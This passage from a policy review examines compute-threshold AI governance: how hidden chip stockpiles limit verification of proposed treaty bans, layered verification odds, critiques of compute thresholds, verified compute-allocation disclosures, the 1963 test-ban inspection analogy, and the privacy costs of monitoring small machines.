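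The tasks also overlap, because every chip that escapes tracking adds to the hidden stock. Koopmanschap and Barten don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on searching, where progress may be harder than on the other tasks. They seem right not to, because if an inspector counts a chip at the factory and follows it to a known building, nobody has to search for it later.

### How low the proposed limits are

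Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals from 2025. One is the treaty proposed by MIRI's researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The others are by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The last two columns show the smallest hidden site that could break each ban in a year, at 40% utilisation and one kilowatt per chip:

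| Proposal | Ban on training above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | H100s that reach the ban in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 80 | 80 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | 800 | 0.8 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 | 80 MW |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 80,000 | 80 MW |

Satellites could probably find the 80 MW site, unless the operator went to great lengths to hide it, but they would probably miss the others. Even the two proposals with the highest thresholds for a ban require a licence above 10^25 FLOP, which a 0.8 MW site could exceed in a year. The limit of detection therefore matters for all four proposals, though under these two the undetected run would be unlicensed rather than banned.

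### The case for layered verification

Baker and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because they take on an easier problem. They cover only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. (Three thousand H100s running for three months perform just under 10^25 FLOP.) They add that a much higher limit, of hundreds of thousands of chips, may be practical because leading developers already work near that scale.

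Within that range, they think states could build six largely separate layers of verification: security features inside the chips, taps on the network, sensors that measure power and similar quantities, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each layer would include some method for every part of the problem, from checking declared work to finding undeclared sites. If the layers fail independently, six that each catch 40% of violations would together catch about 95%.

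Hidden sites weaken this calculation, because nobody can attach a sensor to a chip without knowing where it is. The three technical layers then depend on chip inspections and inventories, which miss any chip that was never recorded. For unrecorded chips, only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence remain, and the figure falls to 78%. If the staff are so loyal that interviews and whistleblower programmes both fail, it falls to 40%.

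Baker and colleagues recognise the problem in general terms, pointing out that a sensible violator would choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. Suppose a verifier has a 95% chance of catching a false declaration and a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site. A careful violator would use an undeclared site and face a 30% chance of being caught, even if the verifier raised the 95% to 99%.

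Harack and colleagues reach a similarly hopeful conclusion from harsher assumptions. Their five-year estimate for verifying rules on data-centre computing assumes that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, and that agreements must cover even secret government work. However, their main tools are for data centres that the verifier knows about. To deter states from leaving sites undeclared, they rely on satellites and intelligence work, which make hiding a site risky but still possible.

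The same gap affects simpler plans. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that an unapproved training run would be extremely hard to hide from inspectors who worked alongside staff and could examine the machines. It compares hiding one to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. The comparison works well for declared data centres, but it assumes that inspectors are present at every site where training takes place.

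Baker and colleagues also don't expect verification to enforce a limit forever, because the same violation takes less equipment each year. They want verification used to monitor the most advanced developers, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is a much more modest aim than permanent prevention, and the evidence on detection supports it better.

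### A ban above 10^24 FLOP

Scher and colleagues want to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They believe it could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to make it safe. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable by the standards governments apply to other risks, such as nuclear accidents. Their proposed agreement would pause progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

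The United States and China would lead it, and it would work as follows:

1. Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.
2. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.
3. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones and check what they were doing. People could go on using existing AI models.
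4. Governments would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify.
5. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The 10^24 limit is well below what leading developers use. Scher and colleagues choose it because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be an irreversible mistake. They also want to prevent such a model from being built, since governments would otherwise have to control its use as well as its training.

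The limit of 16 chips fits the ban fairly well, because 16 H100s would take five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. It fits the lower limits badly, because the same cluster could perform 10^22 FLOP in 18 days, and a developer could skip the approval process without using a monitored facility. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison also lists a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of an existing model, which 16 chips could pass in six months. Below 10^24 FLOP, the agreement would therefore depend heavily on developers' honesty.

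A low limit leaves a margin for failure, even though 80 hidden chips can exceed it in a year. To match the estimated training compute of GPT-5, a hidden project would have to use 66 times the limit. It would need more chips and more staff, and each addition would give monitors another chance to notice it. An agreement that missed some runs just above 10^24 could still stop much larger ones.

Better algorithms would use up that margin. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cluster limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to 0.6 in three years to hold abilities constant. This is their main argument for restricting research, though they accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. Inspectors could watch the researchers involved, who by the paper's estimate number in the thousands or tens of thousands, but a few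 people working on an idea are much easier to hide than a few thousand chips.

Another objection is that an agreement with these powers could help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that states could abuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. They reply that, without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could control a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more. This reply depends on their forecast that superintelligence is near, and a reader who doubts it will see the agreement's costs more clearly than its benefits.

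Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in place as a compromise. A country that abandoned the agreement could then start a large training run quickly. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. They acknowledge that the political will for any of this does not exist and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

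### Is compute the right thing to regulate?

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks rules based on computing power start from a mistake. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications running on the ordinary digital system of chips, networks, software and data. Governing AI in general would therefore require controlling all distributed computing, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He would rather regulate uses that cause particular harms.

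Mueller's argument gets stronger as the threshold falls. At the highest thresholds, the chips are unusual, since few companies make them and few buyers own tens of thousands, and a rule on clusters that large affects almost no one else's computing. But a rule that covers 16 chips affects many universities and small firms, and one that covers a gaming card applies to much the same machines that people use for ordinary computing.

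Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training compute is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between the two is uncertain and keeps changing. Newer small models often outperform older large ones. Better data, fine-tuning and extra computing during use can improve a model without adding much to its original training compute. If lawmakers use thresholds at all, she wants them to adjust the thresholds as the field changes and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

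Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this and still want one. A developer can calculate training compute before a run starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A threshold can therefore decide which developers must test their models and report the results, without implying that every model above it is dangerous. This is largely why the European Union's law treats its threshold as a presumption. If a harmless model exceeds a threshold of this kind, its developer has to do some unnecessary testing and reporting. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, nobody could train that model at all, so Hooker's criticism applies much more strongly to a ban.

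Lawmakers also have to decide whether to raise or lower a threshold. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10^26 FLOP, because leading models use far more computing power than they did when the law was written. Koopmanschap and Barten want thresholds to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach dangerous abilities with less computing power. A threshold meant to single out the leading developers has to rise as their spending grows, so methods that find large sites can still detect the training it covers. One meant to prevent a fixed level of ability has to fall, eventually below what those methods can detect.

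### Rules on companies, models and their use

A company-based rule applies to a developer because of its size or business, regardless of the computing power it uses. California and New York already take this approach in part through their revenue tests. Regulators do not need satellites to find large companies, and a company-wide duty could also cover research that never produces a large training run. But this kind of rule misses secret government projects and new companies with little revenue. It also depends on companies disclosing all their work.

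Rules on capabilities would apply to a model based on what it can do in tests. This addresses Hooker's criticism, since the rules would cover small dangerous models and exempt large harmless ones. But the regulator still has to know that a model exists. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier with perfect tests could still be unaware of hidden models it ought to test.

Rules on deployment govern how people use a finished model. A regulator can try out a public service as any customer would, but this reveals nothing about a model that a company or an army uses privately. Harack and colleagues expect deployment to be harder to govern than development in general. People use models in many places and for many purposes, and even a small amount of use might help someone design a weapon. Checking that use would also expose much more private information than checking a training run. Harack and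 colleagues consider it nearly impossible to control all further fine-tuning of a model if copies of it have spread widely.

Some international agreements don't require a search for hidden chips because nobody has to prove that something isn't happening. According to Harack and colleagues, states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project. They could also share knowledge about AI risks, provided the sender accepts that it might be misused. These agreements are easier to reach, but they don't limit what anyone does elsewhere.

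Governments can also prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for policies worth having even if the feared risks never appear. Such policies should target only serious and irreversible harms, let people keep adopting existing AI, and avoid creating powers that officials could easily misuse. Their recommendations include technology that helps society withstand disruption, more openness about how far companies have automated their own research, and faster work on verification.

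Stronger defences help against a model from any source, including a hidden data centre or a home computer, so they don't depend on finding undeclared compute. Scher and colleagues object that attack may take far fewer resources than defence in some fields, the same worry that Pilz and colleagues raised about biotechnology. Defenders may eventually have the advantage in software, but attackers could still have it until defenders have repaired the important systems. This is a good reason not to rely on stronger defences alone, but they are still worth building because monitoring will miss some projects under any threshold.

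### Verified disclosures of compute use

In a newer proposal, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposed on 10 November that AI companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, with outside auditors checking the figures. A government could then cap the share used to make AI more capable, or a group of companies could agree to a cap.

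Lifland argues that delaying large training runs isn't enough. If researchers keep improving algorithms during the delay, unused improvements build up, and progress jumps once the next run goes ahead. Rivals could also steal the improvements in the meantime. Unlike a threshold on individual runs, a cap on research computing would slow the improvements.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published a detailed version a week later:

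1. The company logs every job with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, who ran it, and links to related jobs.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Staff and AI systems then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and estimate how much capacity sat idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, for example every two weeks. It also describes some 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their computing.
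4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its computing power for research that improves capabilities. With a cap, it uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%, but nobody has built such a system. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that had agreed to use at most 20% for research might really be using 26%, nearly a third more than the agreement allowed. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, the error would amount to 60,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks.

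The disclosures also depend on a complete list of machines. Lifland writes that auditors must confirm both that the computing they can see matches the company's report and that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere. He thinks nearly every plan to slow AI development requires the same checks, except plans that simply switch the chips off. An American company with public accounts and thousands of employees would find it hard to hide a large data centre from its auditors, though a government could do so much more easily.

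The alternatives therefore differ in how much they still depend on finding undeclared compute:

| Approach | Does it depend on finding undeclared compute? |
|---|---|
| International ban or licence above a compute threshold | Yes, and more so as the threshold falls |
| Duties on large companies | Only if a company conceals machines or moves work elsewhere |
| Tests of what models can do | Yes, for models that nobody declares |
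| Rules on deployment | No for public services, yes for private use |
| Verified compute disclosures | Yes |
| Pooled projects and shared knowledge | No |
| Preparing society for dangerous abilities to spread | No |

### How much uncertainty is acceptable?

No monitoring system will rule out hidden compute completely, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven.

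In a hypothetical year with 20 suspicious tremors, four of them secret tests, inspectors who picked sites at random would have a 51% chance of finding at least one test with three inspections and an 85% chance with seven. A seismologist could improve these estimates but couldn't say whether 51% was enough, because that depends on how much harm a missed test would do and how much the inspectors might learn about other secrets while they were there.

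According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

For AI, the acceptable level of doubt depends on what an agreement is for. War on the Rocks considers a limited bargain in which the United States and China declare large training runs to each other and let monitors observe them, but continue developing AI. Its purpose is to avoid surprises, so it could be worth having even if monitors missed some runs. Scher and colleagues want a ban to prevent something they believe could kill everyone, so a single missed project might defeat its purpose. A 50% chance of finding a hidden site might satisfy the parties to the limited bargain but would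 be far too low for the ban.

Even the limited bargain works only if both sides want it. A country that expects its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance has little reason to warn its rival.

Closer monitoring also reveals more sensitive information. A series of simple reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. War on the Rocks therefore warns that improvements in analysis can make an agreement both easier to verify and harder to accept. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could reach a compromise by adjusting the strictness of checks in small steps, as they did over years of negotiation for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They add that if perfect checks covered only 80% of a country's computers, how much a verifier should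 worry would depend on the political reasons for the agreement.

### The cost to privacy of lower thresholds

A government can reduce its uncertainty about small training runs by monitoring smaller machines, but it may then be watching hobbyists as well as large organisations. To finish in a year, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100s, which only a large organisation is likely to own. A run of 10^23 FLOP takes a single server with eight H100s, and a run of 10^22 takes about four RTX 5090 gaming cards, which a hobbyist could keep in a spare room.

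If the cluster limit that Scher and colleagues propose had to keep pace with algorithmic progress, it would also cover computers that fit in a spare room. At 3× a year, the limit would fall to 0.6 H100s after three years, equal to about three gaming cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring consumer computers would work, and they consider it morally undesirable. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposal to large clusters, partly to avoid intruding on consumer hardware.

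Effective monitoring of home computers would need software or circuits that report what the machines are doing and that owners can't remove. Those owners would include journalists, lawyers and political opponents of the government, and officials could later use the same access to look for other things. Private owners, unlike data centres, can't negotiate with inspectors over what they may see or hire experts to check their equipment.

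Harack and colleagues mention a less intrusive option, which is for manufacturers to build consumer graphics cards with limits on what they can do for AI. Nobody would have to watch the owners. But the limits would also affect students and researchers who use gaming cards because they can't afford anything better, and would do nothing about the cards people already have.

Monitoring small machines also has limited benefit, because people who want to misuse AI can fine-tune a downloaded model with far less than 10^22 FLOP. A threshold low enough to catch them would cover an enormous amount of harmless work, and it still wouldn't catch someone who used a downloaded model without modifying it.
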